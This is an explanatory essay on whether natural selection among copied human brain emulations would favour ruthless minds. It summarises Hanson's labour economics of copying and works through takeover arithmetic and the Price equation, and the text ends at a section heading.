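# Would selection among copied human minds favour the ruthless?

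## What is an upload, and what is a copying economy?

An upload is a human mind that runs as software, created by scanning a brain and building a working model of it. Nobody has made one. Economists and philosophers have written about uploads since the 1990s, largely because software can be copied. Anyone with the file and a spare computer could start another copy of a trained lawyer, and the copy would have the same training. Some of these writers conclude that natural selection would then act on human character far faster than it ever has. A more pessimistic version of this conclusion is that ruthless people would win, however kind the first volunteers were. Whether that follows depends on several separate claims.

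### From a brain to a program

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes how an upload, which he later called an "em" (short for emulation), could be made. Researchers learn to recognise small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and to model how each unit's state changes with its inputs. They then take one particular brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Given the same inputs, the model should respond much as the brain would have. Researchers don't need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), adds the physical steps of freezing the brain,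 slicing it, scanning the slices, and using image-processing software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and how strong those connections are.

The model has to work for the same reasons the brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The argument about selection depends on how uploads behave, so it can leave open for now whether they would feel anything. Hanson argues that an upload would at least act as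 if it felt.

It is uncertain whether a dead brain holds enough information to be emulated. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a successful emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. The median guesses for when emulation would arrive were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans. These numbers deserve little weight, because only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference-goers who received the invitation replied. On the related question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough to decode some long-term memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered near 10% and 75%, and few respondents gave a figure close to the median.

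The most advanced brain emulations so far are of the fruit fly, and they are incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, called the largest brain map to date. Researchers disagree about what such a map can do when it is simulated. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put 172,433 model neurons, wired like a female fly's, into a simulated body. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18% when they shuffled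 the wiring. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that set-up and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule, to which the network supplied a single number. Minnick and colleagues concede much of this. When they removed the part of the brain that produces the number and fixed the number by hand, the fly found its way again. In Muñoz Arias's models, the wiring produced reflexes, rhythms and command signals, but no coordinated six-legged walking or stable flight. The startup Eon Systems nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He points out that a wiring map counts the connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strengths, their delays and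 the electrical properties of the cells.

### What an upload could do

If the technology worked, an upload would still need senses and some sort of body, physical or virtual. Hanson expects that one cut off from the world would go mad. As software, an upload could run faster than a brain. Hanson works through a case, on generous assumptions about future computers, in which an upload seven millimetres tall thinks and moves about 260 times faster than we do on about 16 watts, so it would experience a year in less than a day and a half. An upload could also travel over a communication line and keep backups, so that in an accident it would lose only the experience since the last backup.

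An upload could be copied. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. A copy could also be deleted, which means stopping it and giving its hardware to another. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why an employer might want to copy and delete workers throughout the day. Human productivity varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction. An employer could save a worker's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour, but it would create enormous numbers of short lives. It works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, as members of what he calls a superorganism would. Some people might accept it too, and Hanson suggests that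 they would see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk.

In a copying economy, employers can duplicate a trained worker for the price of the hardware needed to run the copy. Like software today, labour is expensive to develop but cheap to reproduce. Hanson warns that an upload who loses one copy to pirates could end up with millions of copies enslaved in secret. He also argues that a few willing workers could push pay down towards a subsistence wage, which just covers an upload's hardware, power and upkeep.

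Hanson's scenario assumes that artificial intelligence proves so hard to build that uploads come first. If the neuroscientists' guess of 2125 is roughly right, AI developers have about a century to build it before uploads arrive, and human uploads might then enter an economy with little use for their labour. The selection argument is therefore best read as a claim about what would happen to uploads if they arrived while human work was still paid.

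### How copying differs from having children

Hanson compares an upload deciding whether to make a copy of itself to a person deciding whether to have a child. Both weigh what the newcomer will cost, how it will live, and how much they want another person like themselves around, but the two decisions have little else in common.

A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs roughly 15 years to reach sexual maturity, plus training for a job. A copy needs no upbringing or training and starts work with its predecessor's skills the day it is switched on. Bostrom therefore puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. Hardware would be one limit, since copies could multiply only as fast as factories made machines to run them. The other limits Hanson sees are economic and political, namely who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them. Copies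 would be easier to finance than children, because a lender could advance a copy the price of its hardware and recover the loan from its wages.

A child receives half of each parent's genes and also absorbs a great deal from teachers, friends and the wider culture, which is one reason devout parents sometimes raise sceptics. A copy begins with all of its predecessor's memories, habits and convictions. Hanson regards copying as a far more reliable way to pass on values than any that parents have, and thinks it leaves less room for ideas from outside the family to interfere.

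However, a copy's values match its predecessor's exactly only at the start. Hanson himself expects a member of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from the rest, in values as in other things. He supports this by claiming that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, which is thin support for a prediction about a million copies. Still, the longer a copy runs, the less anyone can infer about its values from its predecessor's.

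### Three conditions for natural selection

Biologists commonly reduce natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ in some trait, offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait, and individuals with one form of the trait leave more offspring than individuals with another. When all three hold, the more prolific form makes up a growing share of the population. Genes are one way to meet these conditions, but neither genes nor bodies are required.

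Human values are already subject to selection to some extent. Hanson and Bostrom both mention the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that averages about nine children per family and has grown accordingly. But a human generation lasts decades, and in that time the economy, the culture and the price of children all change, so selection always lags behind current conditions. Copying a mind would be much faster than raising a child, which would let selection catch up.

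The first uploads would vary because the people scanned would vary. Hanson supposes that most people today would refuse to work for bare subsistence and that a few would accept. Each person scanned is an original, and all the copies descended from that person form a lineage. Each lineage would keep its original's attitudes, which satisfies the condition on inheritance. Lineages would grow at different rates, because one original might find the thought of a duplicate repellent and never make any, while another might agree to every copy that could support itself.

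A variant's fitness here is the rate at which its running copies increase relative to those of other variants. A variant is any lineage, or branch of a lineage, that differs in the values its copies inherit. A strong urge to copy does not guarantee high fitness. Hanson expects uploads who are shy about copying to dwindle as a share of both population and wealth, but he also expects those who copy wildly, for the pleasure of having copies, to surge at first and lose out later. Over many rounds of copying, a lineage's fitness depends on the return it earns on everything it spends, whether on copies, new skills or rest.

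These conditions would hold by default, but someone could interfere with them. Scanning a single person, or a few very similar people, would remove most of the variation, at least until experience restored some. Giving every lineage the same number of copies would remove the unequal reproduction but leave variation and inheritance untouched. Inheritance looks like the hardest to break, since that would mean deliberately altering the values of each new copy, and commercial incentives favour keeping those values unchanged. Shulman describes groups that delete copies after a limited time, before experience can change their loyalties, which would make inheritance stricter still.

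### A change in the mix, or a change in the mind

If nine out of ten originals refuse to copy themselves and the tenth makes ninety copies, there will be a hundred uploads. The share willing to copy will have risen from 10% to 91%, even though nobody has changed their mind and every upload still has the same character as its original.

Selection changes the make-up of a population, while value drift changes a single mind or lineage through experience, ageing or deliberate editing. Both can move a society away from the values it began with. In Hanson's account, selection among the originals comes first and works fast, until most uploads descend from the few who were willing to work for the least. Little of the original variation is then left to select from, and the pace of further change depends on how quickly values can drift or adapt to harsh circumstances. Drift produces new variants, and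 selection multiplies some of them. People could also speed up the drift. Hanson mentions, without recommending it, using drug-like modifications or even torture on copies restarted again and again from the same saved state. Shulman worries that if some alteration raised output at the risk of madness or changed values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it.

Drift within individual minds and changes in the mix of minds call for different remedies. Restoring every worker from a trusted backup each morning would stop drift but not changes in the mix, because a lineage that had been copied more would still have more backups than the others. Limits on copying would steady the mix but would not stop individual minds from changing.

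In the example of the ten originals, if the tenth was exactly as kind as the other nine, average kindness has not changed, even though one lineage now makes up nearly the whole population. But selection for willingness to copy also spreads whatever other traits the willing happen to have. If billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads filled almost every job, as Hanson thinks possible, the characters of those few dozen people would matter a good deal.

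### The claim, step by step

The argument that copying would hand the world to the ruthless has five steps, and each can fail while others hold.

1. Willing copiers multiply. Some uploads will make copies whenever a copy can pay its way.
2. They come to dominate. Their lineages grow into most of the population, and those who hold back shrink to a small share of it.
3. They are ruthless, which means willing to harm, cheat or dispossess others for gain. Being industrious, that is, willing to work long and hard for little while keeping agreements, does not count.
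4. The population's values therefore depart from those of the originals, even if nearly all the originals were kind.
5. Nothing feasible prevents it.

Hanson argues at length that some copied minds would multiply and dominate, but he expects the winners to be capable, industrious workers who accept low pay and value life even when it is hard. The claim that they would be ruthless needs a separate argument. Copies could, however, depart from the originals' values without becoming ruthless. Bostrom imagines a future of unceasing drudgery spent on improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure, where humour, love, art and games have disappeared because they were unprofitable. This could happen without anyone cheating anyone else. He presents it as a possibility that ought to shake confidence in progress, and says explicitly that he is not predicting it.

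Hanson and Bostrom disagree about prevention. Hanson expects a ban on uploading would only delay it until another country went ahead, and he would rather governments tax uploads and copies than forbid them. Bostrom argues that if evolution leads towards such futures by default, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could change its course.

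## Why would a few willing copiers come to outnumber everyone else?

The first two steps of the argument, that willing copiers multiply and that their lineages come to dominate, rest mainly on labour economics that Hanson worked out in 1994. His reasoning requires only a few people who would accept pay that others turn down. Nobody has to be unusually greedy or ambitious.

### The contract lawyer's loan

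Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he supposes that she doesn't care whether another person like herself exists. She would keep whatever only one of them can have, such as a painting, a spouse or her present job, and the copy would start without them. She must judge whether the copy would find its life worth living. It could earn a lawyer's wages from the first day, so the answer depends on whether those wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

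If wages were well above the minimum, the copy could start with no money, borrow the price of its own brain and body, and still be glad to exist while it repaid the loan. Hanson adds that the lawyer might enjoy the company of copies, which would make her more willing to agree, or dislike the extra competition for work, which would make her less willing. Either way, she will agree if the expected income is high enough.

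Suppose contract lawyers earn 100 a year, repaying the loan for a copy costs 10 a year, and one lawyer thinks a life on 20 is worth living. Her copy would have 90 left after its repayment, so she agrees to be copied. Each new lawyer pushes pay down a little, but she keeps agreeing to more copies until pay reaches 30. A colleague who insists on 50 stops making copies when pay falls to 60, and once it drops below 50 she no longer wants the work herself. Hanson concludes that the number of lawyers would rise but many of the original ones would lose their places, and that a large fraction of those working would be copies of whoever accepted the least.

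This requires more than one willing person. Hanson says in a footnote that there must be too many of them to conspire to keep their wages high. A lineage with a trade to itself would gain by limiting its number of copies, as any monopolist gains by limiting supply, and he expects some lineages to centralise decisions about copying to control prices. Such a lineage could still fill the trade, but with fewer, better-paid copies.

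The willing lineages could also move into other trades. If no upload knew a trade, copies could borrow money to learn it, provided the wage would cover the training. Hanson expects uploads to take longer to take over jobs that need an ordinary body, so janitors should be safer than programmers. He concedes that a large family of similar minds may do badly where employers want creativity, but thinks standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law because they could build a reputation more easily.

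In a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson said his main point about uploads was their cost. Hughes, in a 2004 book, had taken him to mean that uploads would displace people by being far more capable. Hanson suggested that without regulation an upload might earn about a dollar a year. An uploaded lawyer who can live on that can undercut any human lawyer without being better at law.

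### What lenders would look for

Pay would eventually stop falling, and Hanson describes two points where it might. One is a limit set by values, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. The other is subsistence, where a further cut would make workers so much less productive that they could not afford even the poorer life. If everyone shared today's typical attitudes, pay would reach the limit set by values first. But the typical person's attitude matters little, because the few willing to copy themselves for the lowest pay can supply all the workers.

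Lenders would find those few quickly. An upload who is content with 20 is a safer borrower because she can keep up her repayments through a fall in wages that would make a colleague give up. Hanson therefore expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". "Extreme" refers to a willingness to work for very little, and "pliable" presumably means able to adapt to a strange life and to whatever work turns up. Ordinary selection would need many rounds of copying to reveal these people, whereas an investor could test candidates beforehand and fund only the best. Hughes disliked the whole scenario, but he gave a reason to believe this part of it when he wrote that employers already prefer people who work long hours, are perfectly loyal and never organise.

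Lenders would look for ability and reliability as well as modest tastes. Hanson's "lowest wages" are wages per unit of output, so a lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts in a day can charge half as much for each and earn the same. Ability therefore matters as much as frugality. Hanson also suggests that lenders might refuse any upload whose lineage included a deliberate defaulter, or might lend to a lineage as a whole. Under either rule, one copy's deliberate default could leave all the other copies unable to borrow.

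### Why the winners would value a hard life

The lawyer agrees to a copy only if she thinks its life would be worth living. People who think a hard, badly paid life is not worth living refuse, so they are not copied. After many rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from people who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson does not regard this as a misfortune, because these uploads would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. In the debate with Hughes, he added that these uploads would be the poorest individually, but their lineages would have the most total wealth.

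This reasoning has a gap, because selection acts on whether the original agrees to be copied, and she may be wrong about how her copies will feel. A lawyer who mistakenly expected her copies to be content would multiply just as fast as one who was right, at least until the copies' unhappiness began to harm their work. Hanson's argument gives good reason to expect that most copies will come from people who agreed to be copied, but somewhat weaker reason to expect that those copies will be content.

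Hanson also expects the winners to have little fear of deletion. He imagines a venture that might pay very well, but in which the copy will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse because deletion looks like death to them, while those who take it lightly would accept. Suppose a lineage sends a thousand copies into separate ventures, each with a one-in-ten chance of earning twenty times what the copy cost. About 900 copies fail, but the other 100 earn enough to pay for 2,000 new ones. A lineage unwilling to lose copies would miss that growth.

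### Why reckless copying loses

Hanson expects wild copiers to surge at first but lose out later, because they go on making copies after new ones no longer earn enough to cover their cost. The money they lose could have bought copies that earn more, so their lineages end up with less wealth and then with fewer members. The lineages that outlast them can still spend on leisure that makes them more productive in the long run, so Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. He does expect them to give up "frills", meaning pleasures without that benefit.

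He found support for this in work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who analysed which attitudes to investment prosper when investors reproduce asexually. According to *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997), their 1992 paper shows that selection favours patience, accurate beliefs and a logarithmic utility of wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility values going from 100 to 200 as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and is therefore wary of large losses.

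A repeated gamble illustrates why that caution wins. Suppose a lineage can stake any part of its wealth in each round, and the stake either triples or vanishes, with equal chances. Staking everything gives the highest average gain, 50% a round, but the chance of surviving ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. An investor with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75, so one of each leaves her 12.5% richer. After enough rounds, nearly every lineage that staked everything has lost everything, while her lineage has usually grown richer.

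In the thousand separate ventures, by contrast, the copies that succeeded made up for the ones that failed. So a lineage that did well over the long run would gamble freely with single copies but avoid staking the whole lineage on one outcome. But all this assumes that reckless copiers bear their own losses. If they could leave their debts to other people, the correction Hanson expects might come late or not at all.

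### The theory behind it

Hanson relies on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a paper by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990), for the broader claim that selection shapes what people want. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher wages lead workers to have more surviving children, whose labour then brings wages back down. Hansson and Stuart modelled a population whose size depends on economic conditions and worked out which preferences would survive in it. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

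The survivors in this model follow what economists call the golden rule, saving at the rate that gives the highest consumption per person that can be sustained across generations. In the textbook version, a worker equipped with capital *k* produces *f(k)*. If the population grows at rate *n* and capital wears out at rate *d*, equipping new workers and replacing worn-out machines takes *(n + d)k* of that output. The rest, *f(k) − (n + d)k*, is available for consumption. It is largest when *f′(k) = n + d*, where one more unit of capital per worker adds just enough output to maintain itself. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that people who follow the rule give every generation equal weight.

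Collins also describes Hansson and Stuart's argument that harsh environments select for a stronger taste for work and saving, and end up with a sparse population that has a lot of capital per head. Selection for fitness therefore need not produce a large population of people who own nothing.

The theory fits present-day people rather badly. Collins notes that developed Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. A 1994 model by Alan Rogers, which Hanson also cites, predicts less patience because it accounts for relatedness. A daughter carries half her mother's genes, so in a stable population the mother should value benefits to the next generation half as much as benefits to herself. Rogers derived a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year from this. In another post, *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Collins points out that measured discount rates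 are typically above 10%, so people are much less patient than either model predicts.

An exact copy shares everything with its predecessor, so Rogers's reason for discounting the next generation no longer applies. In theory, selection among uploads should therefore produce people more patient than any parent. But the models already overstate how patient humans are, so it would be unwise to use them for exact predictions about uploads. The simpler claim that people who multiply will displace people who don't, if their preferences pass on faithfully, doesn't depend on those predictions.

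### What happened to the Hutterites

Bostrom points out that most people have far fewer children than they could. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom and Hanson both cite the Hutterites, who oppose birth control and see a large family as a divine blessing. Married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had around 10 children each, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*.

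The Hutterites' three original colonies began in South Dakota in the 1870s. By 2009 there were between 47,000 and 55,000 Hutterites, according to an estimate in Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. When a colony nears 150 members, it starts planning a new one, and about half the members move there. The Hutterite population has grown quickly for humans, but it is still a tiny part of North America's population.

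Hutterite growth has also slowed. Sato (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, used a church book to trace the lives of women in one branch of the sect. The number of children per woman fell drastically, beginning with those born in 1931–35. Later marriage could not explain the fall, which came mainly from married women having fewer children after the age of 30. Sato did not settle why they did. Even a community that prizes large families and lives apart from its neighbours can start having fewer children within a generation or two.

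Whether this could happen to uploads depends on how faithfully they pass on their values. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which a preference for many children prevails if children reliably take it from their parents. In the model, small families remain the norm only if new ways of life keep appearing and spreading faster than selection can act against them. Copies would be much closer to the case of reliable inheritance, at least when new. They could later pick up ideas from others, so a steady supply of persuasive new fashions might slow the process.

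In *Cultural Rationality*, Hanson still expects that within a few centuries the descendants of today's Amish, Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) and similar groups will become much more influential than the descendants of the world's current dominant culture.

### Would most people's reluctance stop it?

If 99% of uploads refused to make copies, willing copiers would start at 1% of the population instead of 50%. They would take longer to dominate, but the refusals would not prevent it. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. He offers no survey, but the assumption is modest because it requires only a handful of people among billions. Those few would also have to be capable, get themselves scanned and find a lender.

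Reluctant uploads seem unlikely to win in the end by making fewer copies and giving each one more. Researchers have argued that small human families might eventually leave more descendants because their children are better equipped. But Colleran reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which lineages that breed late and have few children replace prolific ones. She also finds no evidence that small families later gain descendants from their advantages. Among uploads, the lineages that Hanson expects to win already spend on skills whenever that produces more growth than another copy would, so anyone who limits copying further would grow more slowly without gaining an advantage.

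Bostrom distinguishes a group that loses its resources and goes extinct from one that keeps its numbers while its share of population and wealth shrinks. Hanson expects the second, milder outcome for people who refuse to copy themselves. They could upload once, live on their investments and use backups to become practically immortal. He calls the result "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom doubts that such people could keep their property for ever.

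Hanson's conclusion also describes a world with few restrictions. In the debate with Hughes, he said that economists like him start with the simplest model, usually one with little regulation, and then vary it. He accepted that severe limits on the number of copies per person would prevent selection, but called them draconian. Hughes thought controls on copying would make perfect sense.

### If AI does the paid work

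Everything so far assumes that someone will pay uploads to work. Hanson said that human-level AI at a competitive price would end the upload era. He assumed that AI would be hard to build, based on his nine years in AI research, but acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed.

His own point about cost explains why. Suppose an upload's hardware, power and upkeep cost 10 a year. If AI can do the same legal work for 5, no client will pay the upload more than 5, so a new copy cannot cover its running costs, let alone repay a loan. Lenders would stop funding copies for that kind of work. If the AI costs 15, uploads can still compete, but they can never earn more than 15, so only those willing to live on very little would do the work. Falling AI prices would intensify selection for low demands until AI cost less than an upload's subsistence, and then the contract lawyer's argument would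 no longer apply. Uploads might keep some jobs that AI did badly, or that customers wanted a human mind to do.

Contract law may not be one of them. Hanson remarks in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might already have been good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to write the software.

Copying could continue without wages, because an owner of capital could pay for copies out of investment income. If she had 1,000 invested at 5% and each copy cost 10 a year to run, she could support five copies indefinitely. Her lineage could not grow faster than its wealth for long, so this kind of selection would be slower. It would favour people who own a lot, save steadily and like having copies of themselves, whether or not they would have made good employees.

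Public support would instead help the reckless copiers whom Hanson expects to lose under ordinary conditions. Hughes favoured a guaranteed basic income, partly as an answer to the unemployment that uploads would cause. Bostrom warns that a state that promised every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would very quickly go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Until then, each copy would bring its own income, so reckless copiers would no longer suffer for their recklessness and would come to outnumber everyone else.

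People might also copy themselves to gain political power. If every copy had a vote, a lineage could try to win elections by multiplying. Hanson thinks "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and Hughes wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

Bostrom is concerned that the most efficient expanders would tend to be the first to reach unclaimed resources, especially in space. A lineage might therefore send out copies to claim territory even when no employer would hire them, unless AI could claim it more cheaply too.

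## How fast would the population change, and would kindness decline with it?

Hanson's economics gives reasons to expect uploads who are willing to copy themselves to multiply, but it doesn't show how quickly. A handful of them would have to multiply enormously to dominate a world of billions, and how long that would take depends on how much faster they copy themselves than everyone else does. The arithmetic biologists use when one strain of bacteria displaces another also applies to uploads, and it helps to work out what would happen to kindness as the population changed.

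### How quickly a small minority could take over

Suppose there are only two types of upload, eager copiers and reluctant ones, and that copies always take after their predecessors. In each period the number of eager uploads multiplies by *a* and the number of reluctant ones by *b*. After *t* periods, the ratio of eager to reluctant uploads is

*E*ₜ/*R*ₜ = (*E*₀/*R*₀) × (*a*/*b*)ᵗ

The ratio therefore multiplies by the same factor, *a*/*b*, in every period, like money at compound interest. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies this rule to two strains of a bacterium competing inside cultured fruit-fly cells. If the factor is constant, the logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line over time, and the slope gives the factor.

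Suppose, as an invented example, that one upload in a million is eager at the start. The eager double their numbers every month and the reluctant every two months. Over two months the eager multiply by four and the reluctant by two, so the ratio of eager to reluctant doubles. It takes about 20 doublings to get from one in a million to equal numbers, so the eager reach half the population after about 40 months. About 13 months later they make up 99% of it.

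For much of that time hardly anyone would notice the change. The eager would still make up less than 1% of the population after 26 months, then go from 1% to 99% in roughly another 26. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* describes the same pattern for advantageous genes, which spend most of their rise at low frequencies. Chance also matters most while the trait is rare. There would be no takeover if the only eager upload in a million lost her hardware in the first month.

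A small advantage takes much longer to change the population. If the eager gain 1% on the reluctant each generation, they need about 1,390 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. That is about 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years a generation, and 116 years for uploads with a generation of one month. With a generation of one day, which is within the range Bostrom considers possible, uploads would take less than four years.

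The speed of a takeover depends on the difference between two lineages' growth rates, so it isn't enough to know that one grows "twice as fast" as the other. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, therefore criticises biologists who compare strains by dividing one growth rate by the other. A lineage that doubles every century also grows twice as fast as one that doubles every two centuries, but it would need about 4,000 years to do what the eager uploads in the example do in 40 months.

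### When the hardware runs out

The uploads in this example could not keep doubling on schedule for long. After 40 months, one eager upload and 999,999 reluctant ones would have become more than two trillion, and someone would have to build a machine for each. Expanding into space would only delay the limit. Bostrom notes that even settlers spreading out at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, and exponential growth soon overtakes that.

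Suppose the hardware runs out after 20 months, when there are about a billion uploads and 0.1% of them are eager. If everyone keeps the machine they have, the eager stay at 0.1%. If machines go to the highest bidder and the eager can bid more, they will keep displacing the reluctant after the total population stops growing. Chevin describes a similar difference among microbes. If two strains can sustain the same maximum population, the faster-growing one loses its advantage as the population nears that limit, but it keeps the advantage if it can also sustain a larger population.

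Once the hardware is full, a generation is the time it takes for new copies to replace old ones. A population could go through 1,390 rounds of replacement, though it could never double that many times. The rounds might be slow. If new copies take over one machine in ten each month, a full round takes about ten months, and with an advantage of 1% per round, the eager would need more than a thousand years to grow from one in a million to half the population. Uploads don't age biologically, so they could keep their machines until they ran out of money or somebody deleted them.

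The advantage could also shrink as the eager become common. Thousands of copies of one contract lawyer compete mainly with each other for work, so a lineage might grow quickly at first and then slow down once it had filled its trade. Chevin points out that such effects make the advantage depend on how common each type is, so a straight-line projection from the early months would be wrong.

### The Price equation

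Around 1970, George Price worked out a formula that can describe how copying changes a population's average kindness. The average changes for two reasons: kinder people may have more or fewer copies than others, and copies may become more or less kind than their predecessors. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first selection and the second transmission.

To put this in symbols, give each upload a kindness score *z*. Let *w* be the number of running copies that descend from it at the end of the period, counting the upload itself if it is still running. Let Δ*z* be the difference between the average kindness of those copies and the upload's own score at the start. A bar means an average over the population. Then

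Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive if kinder uploads tend to have more copies, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. E means the average.

Frank (2012) derives the formula in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let *q* be the starting share of the population made up by an upload, or a type of upload. Its descendants' share at the end is *q*′ = *qw*/*w̄*, and their average kindness is *z* + Δ*z*. The new population average is therefore the sum of *q*′(*z* + Δ*z*) over all uploads, and the old one is the sum of *qz*. The new average minus the old is the sum of (*q*′ − *q*)*z*, the effect of changing shares, plus the sum of *q*′Δ*z*, the effect of changing minds. Replacing *q*′ with *qw*/*w̄*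 turns these two sums into the covariance and the average above.

Suppose 80 out of 100 uploads are kind, with a score of 1, and 20 are unkind, with a score of 0. Over a year, each kind upload becomes two and each unkind upload becomes three. There are now 160 kind uploads and 60 unkind ones, so the kind share has fallen from 80% to about 73%. In the formula, *w̄* is 2.2 and the covariance is 1.6 − (2.2 × 0.8) = −0.16. Dividing the covariance by *w̄* gives a fall of about 7.3 percentage points.

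Now suppose that one in ten of the 160 kind uploads also turned unkind during the year. That leaves 144 kind uploads out of 220, or about 65%. The transmission part of the formula is −0.16/2.2, the same as the selection part, so selection and uploads turning unkind each lowered the kind share by the same amount.

The equation is true by definition, and some biologists think that makes it useless. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. He thinks the equation defines selection, and that forecasting requires a more detailed model. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs that people learn from one another, and notes that the covariance could change in the next generation.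 Likewise, a census showing that kind uploads had fewer copies this year would not establish that they will have fewer next year.

The result also depends on how much each upload counts. Gardner allows some individuals to count for more than others, for instance because they are larger. Uploads could differ enormously in speed. If ten unkind uploads ran a hundred times faster than 990 kind ones, they would be 1% of the population by headcount but about half of it when weighted by computing time.

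### Four types of upload

Eagerness and kindness are separate traits, so an upload can have either, both or neither. Take ten million uploads, of whom ten are eager. Nine of those ten are kind, and so are nine out of ten of the reluctant. If kindness has no effect on growth, the population changes as follows:

| Share of all uploads | At the start | When the eager reach half | When the eager reach 99% |
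|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and eager | 0.00009% | 45% | 89.1% |
| Unkind and eager | 0.00001% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Kind and reluctant | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |
| Unkind and reluctant | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All kind uploads | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Eager uploads become almost the entire population, but the share of kind uploads stays at 90%. Kind uploads have the same number of copies on average as unkind ones, so the covariance between kindness and copying is zero.

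Kindness would decline, however, if the eager were less kind than everyone else to begin with. If only five of the ten eager uploads were kind, the share of kind uploads in the whole population would fall from 90% to 50% as the eager lineages took over, even though kindness itself didn't slow growth. The fall would then stop, because almost everyone would be eager and the kind would be growing as fast as the unkind. With so few founders, chance could also affect the result. Even if 90% of all eager people were kind, a random ten of them would include three or more unkind ones about 7% of the time.

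Suppose instead that kind lineages end each generation with 1% fewer copies than they would have had if they were unkind. Among the eager, the ratio of kind to unkind starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by 1% per generation. The kind fall to half of the eager after about 220 generations and to 1% after roughly 680. A 10% reduction in copies would bring them down to half in 21 generations, while a 0.1% reduction would take about 2,200. But if kindness gave lineages 1% more copies per generation, the kind would make up almost 99% of the eager after 220 generations.

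Kindness could therefore decline much more slowly than the eager take over. If a generation lasted one month and kindness carried a 1% disadvantage, kind uploads would fall from 90% of the eager to 89% in the first year. When the eager reached 99% of the population, after 53 months, about 84% of them would still be kind. The small disadvantage would keep compounding for as long as copies kept replacing one another, though anyone who checked at 53 months might reasonably think that most of the danger had passed.

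The unkind would therefore win only if their lineages kept growing faster than equally eager kind lineages, and by enough to matter in the time available. That depends on how often cheating benefits the cheater in a copying economy, and on whether clients and lenders reward people they can trust. A less kind group of founders could lower average kindness even if unkind lineages grew no faster, but only to the founders' own average.

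### Why exact copying runs out of variation

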